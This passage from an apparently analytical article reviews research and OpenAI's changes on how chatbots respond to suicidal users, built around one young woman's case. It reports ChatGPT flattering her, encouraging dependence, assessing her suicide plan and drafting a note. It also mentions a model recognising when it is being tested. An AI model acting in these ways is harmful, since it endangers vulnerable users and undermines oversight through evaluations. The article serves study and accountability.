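In their own test, SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues examined nine models, including GPT-4o, which Viktoria was probably using. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as closeness or permission to do something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations with each model, for a total of 810. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and a judging model scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including poor responses to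 self-harm, flattery and encouragement of dependence. The users had instructions not to ask directly for step-by-step help with self-harm, so a chatbot could not do well just by refusing an obvious request.

The score for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, and it rose faster with users who had mania or psychosis than with depressed or insecurely attached ones. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some became unsafe just after the first turn, and others recovered. GPT-4o did worse when users wanted it to approve of risky actions or glorify their condition. Across the nine models, depressed users who wanted their suffering glorified received replies that did more to enable self-harm.

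SIM-VAIL is better evidence than the boundary test that risk rises during a conversation, because its judge gave every turn a graded score, while the boundary test recorded only when the first failure occurred. But SIM-VAIL's conversations could also end early at a violation, and they were short, with a median of eight turns and a maximum of ten. Viktoria could have written that much in a few minutes, and a trend over ten turns may not continue over thousands.

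*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that safe replies fell from 85–100 per cent to 15–44 per cent over about 100 messages. However, the study used three downloadable models, a persistently hostile simulated user and requests unrelated to suicide. Trained psychologists who talk to chatbots at length have noticed something similar. Danielle Schlosser, a co-founder of Mpathic, says in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that the quality of advice tends to fall in extended conversations. AI laboratories pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

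### What real conversations add

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly delusions. A model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which GPT-5.1 then classified. Each test used the original transcript, without the replies generated in earlier tests. This was artificial, since a better reply might have changed what the person wrote next, but it meant that every model responded to the same text.

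To test the effect of conversation length, the team used the same excerpts but added earlier messages from each person's conversation before them. When a user expressed suicidal ideation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm was 30.0 per cent without the added messages and 41.1 per cent with 350 of them. A decline in the user's condition does not easily explain the difference, because the most recent messages came from the same excerpts. But only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the two figures may not cover quite the same people.

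This is the best evidence that a long conversation history is itself a hazard, but it also suggests that length is not the main problem. If the two figures are comparable, nearly three quarters of the failures in the long version would have happened in the short one too. Even if ChatGPT were as safe at message 400 as at message 20, it would still often fail to discourage self-harm.

Moore and colleagues also checked whether the models were just copying the chatbot's earlier behaviour. After they allowed for that, another 100 messages still made the models about four percentage points less likely to discourage harm and about six points more likely to write as though they had a personal relationship with the user. The extra messages had no detectable effect on sycophancy or on replies that helped a user do harm. These results support the idea that closeness builds on itself more than the idea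 that agreement does.

ChatGPT failed Viktoria in both ways. It left out protective steps, such as suggesting that she talk to her mother, and it gave harmful help by assessing her plan and drafting a note. A long conversation history could plausibly explain the missing steps, but on this evidence it explains the harmful help much less well.

The sample was only eighteen people, and their main problem was delusion, not suicidal crisis. The automatic classifications matched human ones about 78 per cent of the time. The test also left out memory, the feature that lets a chatbot use details from earlier chats. When GPT-4o answered the excerpts afresh, it helped users towards harm in 6.7 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 11.7 per cent in the original conversations. The team expected a drop because it had deliberately chosen harmful conversations, but it thinks memory or hidden instructions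 in the real product may also have contributed to the difference. Memory could also make replies safer. OpenAI has since reported better safety scores after giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs.

### Recognising danger is not the same as responding well

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk and Refusal* that reminding a model of the danger does little good by itself. A reminder is the obvious fix if a long conversation makes a model lose track of the danger. The researchers gave eight models about 3,250 social media posts from three collections on suicide and self-harm. Each run included a label describing the risk in the post, a response protocol written with clinicians, both, or neither. GPT-5-nano then checked each reply for refusal to engage and for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information.

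With the label alone, the models that had often refused did so less often, but the replies did not become safer. On posts from Reddit, the share of replies with at least one fault rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the model Viktoria probably used, the share rose from 39.4 to 56.7 per cent. Some models' replies were more attentive to the person but contained bad information, such as support services that were irrelevant or not credible.

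The clinicians' protocol worked much better. Without the label, it significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons. With the label, it did so in all 24, though between 1.9 and 3.3 per cent of replies to the Reddit posts still had a fault. The protocol instructed the models to acknowledge what the person had disclosed, check on immediate safety and help the person reach support. OpenAI's rules of April 2025 did not include that safety check. Goel's team developed the protocol and adapted the scoring rules, so the scoring may favour replies that follow the protocol, but the improvement is so large that this probably does not explain all of it.

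The team then examined how six of the models represent messages internally, as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. The further a new message lies in the harmful direction, the more likely the model is to refuse it. The team left suicide and self-harm out of the calculation, yet the measure also predicted which suicidal posts a model would refuse. Given one refused post and one answered post, it scored the refused one higher 88 to 93 per cent of the time in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models seem to refuse people in distress partly through the same process they use to refuse dangerous requests.

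When the researchers suppressed that process, Llama's refusals of Reddit posts fell from 34.0 to 0.3 per cent, but the share of replies with a fault rose from 48.2 to 71.9 per cent, and fewer replies mentioned the risk of suicide. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the researchers restored some of the tendency to refuse while the clinicians' protocol was in place. Refusals increased, but only 3.7 per cent of the replies had a fault, compared with 44.7 per cent without the protocol. Whether a model refuses is therefore partly separate from how well it supports someone.

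The evidence on how a model gets from recognizing suicide risk to writing a reply is more tentative. Goel and colleagues traced 20 inattentive replies by three very small models. In one model, signs of distress led to hedging. In another, signs of suicide risk led to an apology in the style of an online forum. In the third, signs of suicide risk activated ideas about crisis services, but the reply was a general letter of support. If larger models work similarly, they can detect that someone is suicidal and still write a useless reply.

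That would fit the messages in which ChatGPT told Viktoria it must not describe suicide methods. It had evidently identified the subject, but it does not ask about her safety in the BBC's extracts. The comparison is loose because Goel and colleagues tested single posts and did not examine the internals of any model that runs ChatGPT.

### Ukrainian, Spanish and other languages

There is much less evidence on other languages. Searches of medical databases, preprints and the wider web found no published test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users in Russian. There is little research on chatbots and suicide risk in any language. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review updated in 2026, found only eleven primary studies that met its criteria. *DistressBench*, a crisis test published in October 2026, covers only English.

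Safeguards may work less well in Russian than in English, because English supplies much of the text from which models learn and probably an even larger share of the examples and ratings that developers use for safety training. A model could write fluent Russian but have seen very few examples of a good reply to a suicidal person in that language. But Russian is one of the more common languages online, so results from languages with less text may exaggerate the problem for Russian.

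The test closest to Viktoria's circumstances is in Ukrainian. For *SPLIT*, Chorna (2026) used GPT-4o to help write 500 prompts about stress, panic, loneliness, tension and displacement within Ukraine, and gave them to three models in English and Ukrainian. A native Ukrainian speaker rated 300 of the replies from 1 to 5. Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 3.70 for empathy in English but 2.58 in Ukrainian, and its score for natural language fell from 3.92 to 2.16. Gemini 2.5 Flash's empathy score fell from 3.44 to 2.72, while DeepSeek-V3's rose slightly, from 3.14 to 3.56.

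A drop in quality is therefore common but not inevitable. These scores come from one rater and measure empathy, not whether a model withholds dangerous information or refers someone to help. A reply can be clumsy and still be safe, whereas the content of ChatGPT's replies to Viktoria was dangerous. She also told the BBC that she found ChatGPT friendly and amusing, so stiff language does not seem to have been the problem in her case.

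Chorna's most useful finding may be that the human and automatic judges disagreed about how well the replies took account of the user's culture. Three language models scored Gemini and LLaMA higher on this in Ukrainian than in English, while the human rater did the opposite. Across the 300 replies, the human and automatic scores had a correlation of −0.095, which means practically no agreement. SIM-VAIL and the boundary test both relied on language models as judges. A similar test in Russian would need readers who speak it, or it might miss real problems.

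Cheng and colleagues compared models' safety in English and Chinese and found that the models crossed boundaries significantly more often in Chinese. They suggest that Chinese speakers often express distress less directly, so a model may offer comfort when it should detect a risk. That explanation would not apply to Viktoria, who stated her intentions plainly.

Understanding distress in another language may be easier than responding to it. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared models trained on Arabic transcripts with models trained on English translations of the same calls. Translation did not lower the best result, and the best English model identified 88.9 per cent of the high-risk calls. If that holds elsewhere, a company could run its classifiers on a translation when it lacks good ones in the user's language. However, the models in this study only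 assessed risk and did not reply to callers.

Chacón Sartori built EMPATH for both Mexican Spanish and American English but has reported only the Spanish results, which can't show whether Spanish speakers get worse replies. His results also show how unreliable a single test is. He ran simulated conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and had a judging model score them on 19 measures. The three models had similar averages, from 8.05 to 8.79 out of 10. He then repeated everything five times with the same characters and instructions. Claude's score for providing suitable crisis services ranged from 2 to 10, although Claude was the most consistent of the three models overall. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for detecting a crisis in the first round but averaged 9.4 over the five repeats.

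Some of that variation may come from the simulated users, whose messages also changed from run to run. Even so, two people with the same problem could receive very different help from the same chatbot, and so could one person on different evenings. This makes the mixture of refusals and harmful replies that Viktoria received seem less puzzling. Such a mixture could occur even in a short conversation, and in any language.

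### The wrong country's number

A user's location can cause problems regardless of language. Wojciech Pichowicz and two other Polish researchers tested 29 chatbots, of which 24 were mental health products and five were general chatbots, including ChatGPT. They sent increasingly serious messages modelled on the Columbia scale and found that the chatbots often gave wrong emergency numbers. They rated 15 chatbots' responses as marginal, 14 as inadequate and none as adequate.

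Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 23 of the chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country. Science in Poland's *Mental health chatbots fail to respond adequately to suicide risk* describes this as the most common error.

No chatbot was judged adequate, partly because the standard was strict. Pichowicz thinks a chatbot should say outright that it cannot help and that the person should seek professional help at once. Goel and colleagues would count a reply containing only that as a failure to engage, and OpenAI's rules were that the model should stay in the conversation. This disagreement does not affect the finding on phone numbers, because a number that does not work is useless under any standard.

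This is also one of the easier faults to repair. An ordinary program can look up the right service for the user's country, so the number doesn't have to come from the model. In August 2025, the month after Viktoria's conversations, OpenAI said it had begun adapting its crisis resources to places in the United States and Europe. Her case was a different failure, since the BBC found that ChatGPT gave her no number at all.

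### Which explanations fit Viktoria's case

The tests reasonably support the idea that Viktoria's long history with ChatGPT made it less protective. OpenAI admitted the general problem, SIM-VAIL found it over a few turns in a group of models that included GPT-4o, and DelusionEval found it over hundreds of messages in real chat histories. This could explain why ChatGPT kept her company and did not direct her to her mother or a doctor. The explanation would be weaker if she usually started new chats, because ChatGPT would then have had much less of the history in its context.

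Chance is also a well-supported explanation. Models give different replies to the same situation, and someone who writes for hours a day will see more of the bad ones. This could explain why ChatGPT's harmful replies were mixed with refusals, even if it was no less safe in July than in January.

The assessment of her plan and the suicide note are harder to explain. In DelusionEval, longer histories did not detectably increase harmful help, so GPT-4o may have given such help too readily in chats of any length. The Raines make a similar claim about the model's design. The research group Transluce found that newer models still help too readily with farewell notes, according to Axios' *Study* (2026).

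It is still a guess that using Russian made ChatGPT's replies to Viktoria worse. The results in Ukrainian and Chinese make it plausible, but neither test included ChatGPT, and ChatGPT reportedly gave Adam similar replies in English. It is also a guess that OpenAI's classifiers missed the danger because they were weaker in Russian, or that memories stored in Viktoria's account influenced the replies.

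OpenAI could test most of this if Viktoria agreed and it still had the model and her conversations. It could generate the next reply to her July messages in Russian and in English translation, each with and without the full history. If clinicians who know both languages read a few hundred replies from each of the four versions, the results would show how much the conversation's length and language had each contributed. Repeating the test without the stored memories would show whether those had mattered too.

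## What OpenAI changed, and its own figures

OpenAI does not appear to have published any experiment of that kind, but it has changed ChatGPT repeatedly since the spring of 2025 and released figures on how well some of the changes work. Most of the changes came after Viktoria's conversations in July 2025, so they are mainly relevant to an adult who might write the same things today.

### The April update and the return of GPT-4o

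In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI trained such updates on millions of comparisons made by ChatGPT users. Citing the New York Times, the article adds that OpenAI measured success by how many users returned each day and week, and that managers overrode an internal team's warning that the planned update was sycophantic. OpenAI has denied that it aims to hold people's attention.

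Restoring an earlier version is a quick fix because the developer already has it and knows how it behaves. But The Decoder reports that the restored GPT-4o was still sycophantic. Viktoria was probably using that version in July, and the rollback did not protect her.

OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. The subscribers most attached to GPT-4o could therefore keep using it, while free users stayed with GPT-5 and its safe completions.

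### Parental controls

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent or guardian link their account to a teenager's. Once the accounts are linked, the parent can receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Adam Raine might have benefited if the controls had existed in April 2025 and his parents had used them. They would not have covered Viktoria, who was 20.

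OpenAI has since added other protections for teenagers. Its system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes some of them. When ChatGPT classifies a user as under 18, it should not present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage contact with parents, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people. These protections may still have serious gaps. In October 2026, Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reported that the charity Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas of ChatGPT for Teens.

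Viktoria needed much the same encouragement at 20. OpenAI has applied part of the rule to users of all ages. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users. A model that followed this rule would not have told Viktoria to write to it if she did not want to contact anyone personally.

### The update of 3 October 2025

When the BBC asked about Viktoria, OpenAI pointed to improvements it had made in October. The main one was a new version of GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, which it released on 3 October. Before the release, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations about suicide, psychosis, mania and emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI then trained the model further and compared it with earlier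 versions.

The company also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Subscribers who had gone back to GPT-4o could therefore still get a newer model's reply in a crisis, but only if the system detected the crisis.

OpenAI's best-known result comes from an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. A grading program decided whether each reply met the company's rules. The share of replies that complied rose from 77 per cent for the August version of GPT-5 to 91 per cent for the October version. The failure rate fell by about three fifths, from 23 to 9 per cent.

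The test most relevant to Viktoria's case compared the new model with GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged the models' replies in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new model (n=630). OpenAI did not publish the two rates behind this percentage. The rate could have fallen from 40 to about 19 per cent or from 10 to about 5 per cent, and a person in danger would be far more likely to get an undesired answer from the new model in the first case.

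The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which makes the 52 per cent figure less precise but doesn't mean it is too high. If they made random mistakes, they would mark some good replies as bad and some bad ones as good for both models, which would make the models look more alike than they are. A bias towards the new model would be more worrying. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, and if they did, they may have expected the new one to be better.

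OpenAI also tested long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable. The results it showed were for conversations where users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Those results cover part of what went wrong for Viktoria, but not the replies that devalued her or kept her writing to the chatbot.

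OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new model raised the share of acceptable replies from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5 to 89.0 per cent when they asked for self-harm instructions. The model still did worse on requests for instructions, where a single failure can be most dangerous.

The October update came three months too late for Viktoria, but it is the kind of fix that could have helped her. Adults using the default model received it without changing a setting, naming a contact or paying. OpenAI gave no separate results for Russian or any other language. Its network of clinicians has worked in 60 countries, which makes it less likely that the company considered only American users, but that is little evidence of how well the model writes to a suicidal person in Russian.

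### From a test score to a number of people

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the company had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. The same share would then be more than 1.5 million people.

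The 1.2 million figure is uncertain, and OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates considerably. If its method wrongly counted one in every thousand ordinary users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. Missing people who hide their intentions would have the opposite effect and make the count too low.

This number cannot be multiplied by the 9 per cent failure rate to conclude that 108,000 people a week receive a bad reply, because OpenAI deliberately filled its tests with conversations that were likely to produce failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes these conversations as typically very long and already containing bad replies from older models that the new model has to recover from.

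The two figures also measure different things. The 9 per cent refers to replies in a test, while the 1.2 million refers to people, who may each receive many replies in a week. Suppose that in real use one relevant reply in 1,000 broke the rules, and that each person received 20 relevant replies a week. Each person's chance of getting at least one bad reply would be 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent, which is roughly 24,000 people a week. At one reply in 10,000, it would be about 2,400 people. Both rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the real rate, which OpenAI left out.

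OpenAI said that in real use the October update and other new safeguards had reduced replies that broke its rules on suicide and self-harm by 65 per cent. To calculate that reduction, it must have had some estimate of the rates before and after. It explained in November 2025 that the results had wide margins of error because bad replies were so rare and its trials on live users so small. That is a reason for caution about publishing the rates, but OpenAI could have published them with those margins. Readers would then have known whether the remaining failures affected hundreds of people or tens of thousands.

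City AM's *ChatGPT* made a broader criticism, calling the October upgrade an "illusion of care". That seems too harsh, since clinicians judged that the change roughly halved undesired answers, but it's a reasonable warning that a percentage reduction doesn't prove safety.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, six days after the BBC's report. On the difficult tests, its faster version did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance. Early measurements on live users showed no clear change for suicide and self-harm. Improvements in one model do not always carry over to the next, so OpenAI has to test each new model for them.

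GPT-4o remained available to paying adults until 13 February 2026. OpenAI said it retired the model because use had declined, with only 0.1 per cent of users still choosing it each day. The Wall Street Journal, cited by The Decoder, reported that safety was also a reason. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

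The two reasons are compatible. Even 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them were distressed to lose GPT-4o. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer from Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and called its removal "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, feared that losing it could lead to suicides.

Estrella's account deserves serious attention because a model that harmed some suicidal users may have helped others, and lawsuits mostly reveal the harm. But his experience doesn't show that he needed GPT-4o in particular, since a newer model might have helped him too. The risk of losing the model suddenly was a better argument for phasing it out gradually than for keeping it indefinitely. OpenAI announced the retirement date in late January, which gave users about two weeks' notice.

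Retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT was a more certain protection against that model for someone like Viktoria than any filter, because it did not depend on her consent or on a classifier that worked in Russian. It did not fix the faults of the models that replaced GPT-4o. Transluce noted in August 2026 that developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so another company's app could still have run it.

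### Trusted Contact and the problem of false alarms

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began letting adults name one other adult in ChatGPT's settings as a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation.

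A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, aiming to finish in less than an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks the contact to check in and links to expert advice, but doesn't include any of the conversation.

In August 2025 OpenAI had described human review only for threats to other people. It now also had a process for self-harm, at least for adults who had signed up.

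Human reviewers are useful because even an accurate classifier can flag more people who are not at risk than people who are. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk, the same 0.15 per cent as in OpenAI's estimate, and a classifier is right 99 per cent of the time, both for them and for everyone else. It finds 1,485 of the people at risk and misses 15. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only about 13 per cent of its 11,470 flags are correct, so if each flag led straight to an alert, about seven in eight contacts would be worried unnecessarily.

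If a reviewer then reads each flagged conversation and is right 95 per cent of the time, again for both groups, the reviewers confirm about 1,411 of the real cases and 499 of the false ones, so roughly three quarters of the alerts are correct. They also reject 74 people who are in danger, and the review delays every alert. These accuracy figures are invented, and the second check would help less if reviewers misread the same ambiguous messages that confused the classifier.

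OpenAI can also reduce the reviewers' work by making the classifier stricter. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000 and found 80 per cent of those at risk, the reviewers would have about 2,200 conversations to read instead of 11,470. But it would miss 300 people at risk, and the reviewers would not see their messages.

The right balance depends on what happens after a flag. A sensitive classifier can trigger a helpline number, which does little harm if the user is safe. For alerts to relatives, the stricter classifier and the human check make more sense. OpenAI gave no error rates when it announced Trusted Contact, so outsiders cannot tell which balance it chose.

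Viktoria would have been old enough to use the feature and could have named her mother or one of her Polish friends. But she would have had to do so before the crisis, or during it, when ChatGPT was encouraging her to rely on the chatbot. The people who most need a trusted contact may be the least likely to choose one. It's also unclear whether OpenAI's reviewers could have judged long conversations in Russian within an hour.

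OpenAI could reach more of these people with the feature if ChatGPT suggested it when a user starts to write for hours a day, well before any mention of suicide. The user would still decide whether to use it.

### Notes carried from one chat to the next

A week after Trusted Contact, OpenAI described a change that needs no action from the user. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a separate model, trained for safety work, writes short factual notes when a conversation contains signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use these "safety summaries" in a later chat if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it does not use them to personalise ordinary replies.

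The announcement also described training to help the model notice warning signs that build up within one conversation. OpenAI said safe responses "improved by 50%" in difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. They improved by 39 per cent in tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

OpenAI gave no baseline for either figure. A 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 60 to 90 per cent, or from 20 to 30 per cent, which would leave the model still failing most of the time. If the 50 per cent figure means that the rate of safe responses became one and a half times as high, the old rate cannot have been above 66.7 per cent, because the new one cannot exceed 100. At least a third of the earlier responses in this test therefore fell short of what OpenAI wanted. By the same reasoning, the 39 per cent gain implies that at least 28 per cent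 fell short without the summaries. The tests were hard by design, so these are not failure rates for ordinary users, but they show that much still needed fixing seven months after the October update.

OpenAI also checked the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because an error in a summary could affect a person's later chats. For example, ChatGPT might treat someone who had asked how to help a suicidal friend as the one in danger. That would be irritating, but a summary that left out a user's suicide plan would be worse. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

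The summaries would have reached an adult like Viktoria automatically, and would have helped most if she often started new chats. But her requests in July were unambiguous, and Goel and colleagues found that reminding a model of a danger helps less if it responds badly even when the danger is obvious. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to act on the summaries more carefully, which is a better fix than a reminder alone.

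### The system cards of 2026

The clearest evidence that safety can decline comes from OpenAI's own system card for the August 2026 update of ChatGPT. OpenAI tested each model on a fixed set of difficult conversations, mostly drawn from real use, and in conversations with simulated users that adapted to its replies. The table gives the percentage of replies about self-harm that did not break OpenAI's policies.

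| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4 | 90.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 93.2 | 91.1 |

The June update greatly improved ChatGPT's replies to simulated users, but on 6 August OpenAI replaced the updated model with Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and gave free users a new default, apparently Luna. Sol gave unacceptable replies to simulated users 9.9 per cent of the time, three times the June model's 3.3 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that the fall in Sol's score was statistically significant.

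These rates are per reply, so the chance of at least one violation grows as a conversation gets longer. If each reply were independent, a ten-reply conversation would contain no violation about 71 per cent of the time with the June model and about 35 per cent with Sol. Even if bad replies cluster in certain conversations, the difference is big enough to matter. It hardly showed up in the fixed conversations, which is a good reason to keep testing with simulated users.

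OpenAI released Sol anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the results of its tests and these experiments differed. It ran the tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, such as classifiers, so real users should have had more protection than in the tests.

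That defence is reasonable, but experiments on live users can easily miss a rare problem. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, so an experiment covering a million messages would include about 500 of them. If the rate of unacceptable replies to those messages doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, the number would rise from five to ten, a difference that could easily be chance. A much larger experiment would be more convincing, but OpenAI did not report the size of its August experiment. Without that information, a significant fall in a test built to reveal such failures was a good reason to delay the new default until the company understood the fall.

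A month later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests with simulated users on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Sol had done worse than the June model, so this improvement does not show that Astra regained the earlier level. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations that reveal an intention to self-harm only when read as a whole, with and without information from earlier chats. It reported significant gains on all of these tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was also less likely than Sol to refuse harmless requests, which matters because a model can appear safe by refusing too much.

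OpenAI published another system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. It kept the simulated users and added the company's new test, MentalHealthBench. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November with the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A person in Viktoria's position might not get a reply from either model, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents them as models for ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and outside developers. For most people in distress, the safety of the model that answers ordinary chats on free accounts therefore matters more than the safety of the strongest model.

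### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI writes the rules for ChatGPT, builds the tests, designs the grading programs and decides whether a result is good enough for release. A company in that position can mislead itself without being dishonest, because its tests will probably leave out the same problems as its rules.

In October, OpenAI announced that the share of replies "compliant" with its desired behaviour had risen from 50 to 97 per cent for emotional reliance, and from 27 to 92 per cent for psychosis and mania. The addendum gives the same scores under the label "not_unsafe", which means only that a reply contained nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. The 91 per cent for suicide probably means the same. If so, a reply could pass without asking the person directly about suicide or finding out how urgent the danger was, which are the first two steps of good care. Outside research has since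 found a similar gap, with chatbots often recognising distress but failing to refer people to help (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*).

OpenAI warns that its policies, grading programs and test conversations change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not comparable. The 91 per cent of October 2025 and Sol's 90.1 per cent of August 2026 come from different tests, so nobody outside the company can use them to work out whether ChatGPT became safer over those ten months. Readers could follow the trend if OpenAI kept one set of conversations unchanged and did not train on it.

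OpenAI says that its tests of the general alignment of Astra, a newer model, have limits because the model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI did not report that this affected its tests with simulated users in distress. But if a model recognised a simulated user, it might behave better than it would with a real one, and better scores would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real conversations.

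OpenAI responds to the criticism that it grades itself by saying it has increasingly involved other people. Clinicians judged the October model, and more than 80 licensed experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark OpenAI published in September 2026. Other researchers can use it to test models from OpenAI and its competitors on the same conversations. OpenAI also published the August decline, although it made a new product look worse than the one it replaced.

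These are real answers, but some are stronger than others. Clinicians who advise OpenAI bring knowledge that it lacks, but the company still chooses the questions they answer and the results it publishes. An open benchmark is more useful because others can repeat the test, though a developer can train its models to do well on it. OpenAI went further when it gave Transluce anonymised information about real use and special access to its models. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis, which supports OpenAI's claim of progress more strongly than another score from the company would.

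Outsiders still cannot check what happens in real conversations. OpenAI could let independent clinicians draw two random samples of conversations, with identifying details removed: one from those its systems had flagged for suicide risk and one from those they had not. The flagged sample would show how often ChatGPT replied badly to people the systems had identified as at risk. Only the unflagged sample could reveal people the systems had missed, and it would have to be very large because suicidal conversations are so rare.

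## What independent tests of newer models found

The best outside measurement from the time of Viktoria's conversations appeared in *Psychiatric Services* on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times with each chatbot, and recorded whether it answered directly. They grouped the questions into five levels of risk based on clinicians' judgements.

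The chatbots generally did well at the lowest and highest risk levels, HealthDay (2025) reported. At the second-highest level, ChatGPT answered directly 78 per cent of the time, according to 404 Media. The chatbots also hesitated to answer questions from people seeking therapeutic help, which is nearly the opposite of what a clinician would want.

A direct answer is sometimes appropriate. For example, one of the medium-risk questions comes from a person who has suicidal thoughts and wants advice, and a chatbot should answer it. The measure is most informative about safety at the two highest risk levels, where nearly all the questions ask for information on means of suicide.

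In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues put the same questions to three newer OpenAI models, again 100 times each. At the highest level, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly. GPT-5.1 did so 14 per cent of the time, almost entirely because of one question. At the next level down, GPT-5 answered directly 34 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 56 per cent. That level has only five questions, so a change in how a model handles one of them can move its average by 20 points. Even so, GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released just after the BBC's report, did no better than the ChatGPT of 2025.

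These questions reach the model with no conversation around them, so tests with whole conversations are closer to Viktoria's case.

### Transluce's 50,000 conversations

Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, published what it calls the most expansive independent evaluation of this kind on 31 August 2026. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. The simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations, each about 20 messages long, with 77 model versions released by eight developers between May 2024 and July 2026.

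Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are exploratory, so a high rate of one doesn't necessarily mean that users come to harm.

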